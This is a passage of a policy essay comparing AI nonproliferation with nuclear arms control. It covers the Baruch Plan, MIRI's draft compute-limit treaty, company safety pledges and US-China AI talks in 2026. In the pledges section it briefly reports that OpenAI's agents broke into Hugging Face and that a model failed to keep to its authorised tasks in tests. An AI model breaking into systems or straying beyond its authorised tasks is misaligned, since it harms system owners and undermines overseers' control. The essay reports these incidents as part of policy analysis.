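Buyer countries also know that foreign supply can be cut off. Iran used unreliable foreign supply as an argument for enriching uranium at home, and China's small orders for Nvidia's H200 chip may reflect the same worry. Open-weight models also make it less attractive to accept rules in exchange for access, since a country that refuses the rules can still get a model only months behind the best.

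For AI, a guarantee would also have to offer more than protection. South Korea wanted a bomb mainly for protection, which an American promise could supply. A country that chooses not to build advanced AI would want protection from hostile AI, but it might also want the jobs, tax revenue and companies that come with its own industry. Access to someone else's model provides only part of that.

### A treaty and an agency

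OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most powerful AI. The IAEA checks promises that most governments were willing to make because they had little use for a bomb. Nearly every government wants advanced AI, so an AI agency would ask them to give up much more.

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created a stronger body than the IAEA. This international authority would have owned or controlled the mines and plants that could supply a bomb, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first and rejected the plan.

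Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the early attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that even radical plans can win wide support when people are frightened of a technology, but that some of the support is shallow or cynical. Secrecy probably did harm, because it kept the public and many officials from understanding what they were deciding. A country that is behind in AI may object to a freeze for the same reason the Soviet Union did, that it would keep the country behind, and the leading country may refuse to stop until it trusts the inspectors.

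The most detailed recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitors any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement would also ban research that makes dangerous AI easier to build or compliance harder to verify.

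The ban on research is the most intrusive part of the draft, and it is there because the compute needed to train a given model keeps falling. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about two years, and the limit will no longer stop it. The NPT has no such ban, so its members may study and improve centrifuges. Inspectors would also find research harder to police than uranium, since a few people can test a new algorithm on a small computer.

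Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute as the draft agreement would allow, and anyone can download the model. The agreement could keep later models from going much further, but it could not remove the ones already published. The institute says governments do not yet have the political will to adopt its proposal.

Events since then have not brought a treaty closer. According to Interfax-Ukraine (2026), Trump said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed any international regulation that could restrain AI, though he accepted that the technology carried some risks.

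### Pledges and norms in 2026

The norm against nuclear weapons made it harder for governments to justify a weapons programme, though the norm alone probably never stopped a frightened government. AI companies have made safety promises that could grow into a similar norm. In 2026 they kept some of these promises when the danger was obvious, but weakened others when they feared falling behind.

In February the AI company Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplow found that members of the NPT likewise have less reason to hold back if they expect others to cheat.

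OpenAI's recent decisions give more reason for hope. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Both decisions involved some sacrifice, but OpenAI was reacting to failures of its own systems, which also threatened its reputation and its customers. A company has much less reason to hold back a model that works well but could help a stranger do harm.

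On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and carries no legal penalty for a company that breaks it. Outside auditors could still matter, because they would let each company see whether its rivals were complying. The accord does not bind foreign companies, including the Chinese developers of many leading open-weight models.

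The United States and China have also begun to talk about AI. In September they agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should be launched unless a human is involved. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

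The military understanding is the closest thing so far to a norm between the two governments. Both give up little under it, because neither wants a computer to start a war and both can still build more capable models. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance. Their disputes over chips continue, and China's ministries have objected to the November rule. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

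Falling costs do not directly weaken norms, but each year more people can afford to break them. An anonymous user of an open-weight model also has little reputation to lose.

### Skill that a model can copy

A lack of practical skill delayed several centrifuge programmes, even when they had foreign drawings. Training a leading AI model also takes tacit knowledge. Engineers have to choose the data, keep thousands of chips working together and recognise when a run is going wrong, and much of what they know about doing this is never published. Companies pay a great deal to hire people who have done it before, as Iraq did with German centrifuge engineers.

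A finished model largely removes this barrier for its users. Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages: people gain access to it, they put it into use, they fit it into a larger system, and others respond to limit its effects. Pakistan spent years on the second stage. Somebody who downloads a model can often finish that stage the same day, because the model's parameters already contain the skill of the people who trained it. The third stage, fitting the model into a dangerous project, may still be difficult.

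AI could also give people skills whose scarcity used to limit the spread of other dangerous technologies. Unlike a set of drawings, a model can answer follow-up questions and help find out why an experiment failed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this in a laboratory with 153 novices. About 5% of those with AI models completed a series of tasks needed to build a virus, compared with 7% of those who had only the internet, so there was no sign that the models helped them finish. The AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks, but those differences could have been chance. The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so its result may already be out of date.

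Montgomery expects AI to have little net effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. It could help engineers design and test centrifuge parts more quickly, but it could also help other governments find the factories that make them. Building the centrifuges would still take time, and somebody might notice before they were finished. A hacker with similar help from AI may finish an attack before anyone notices.
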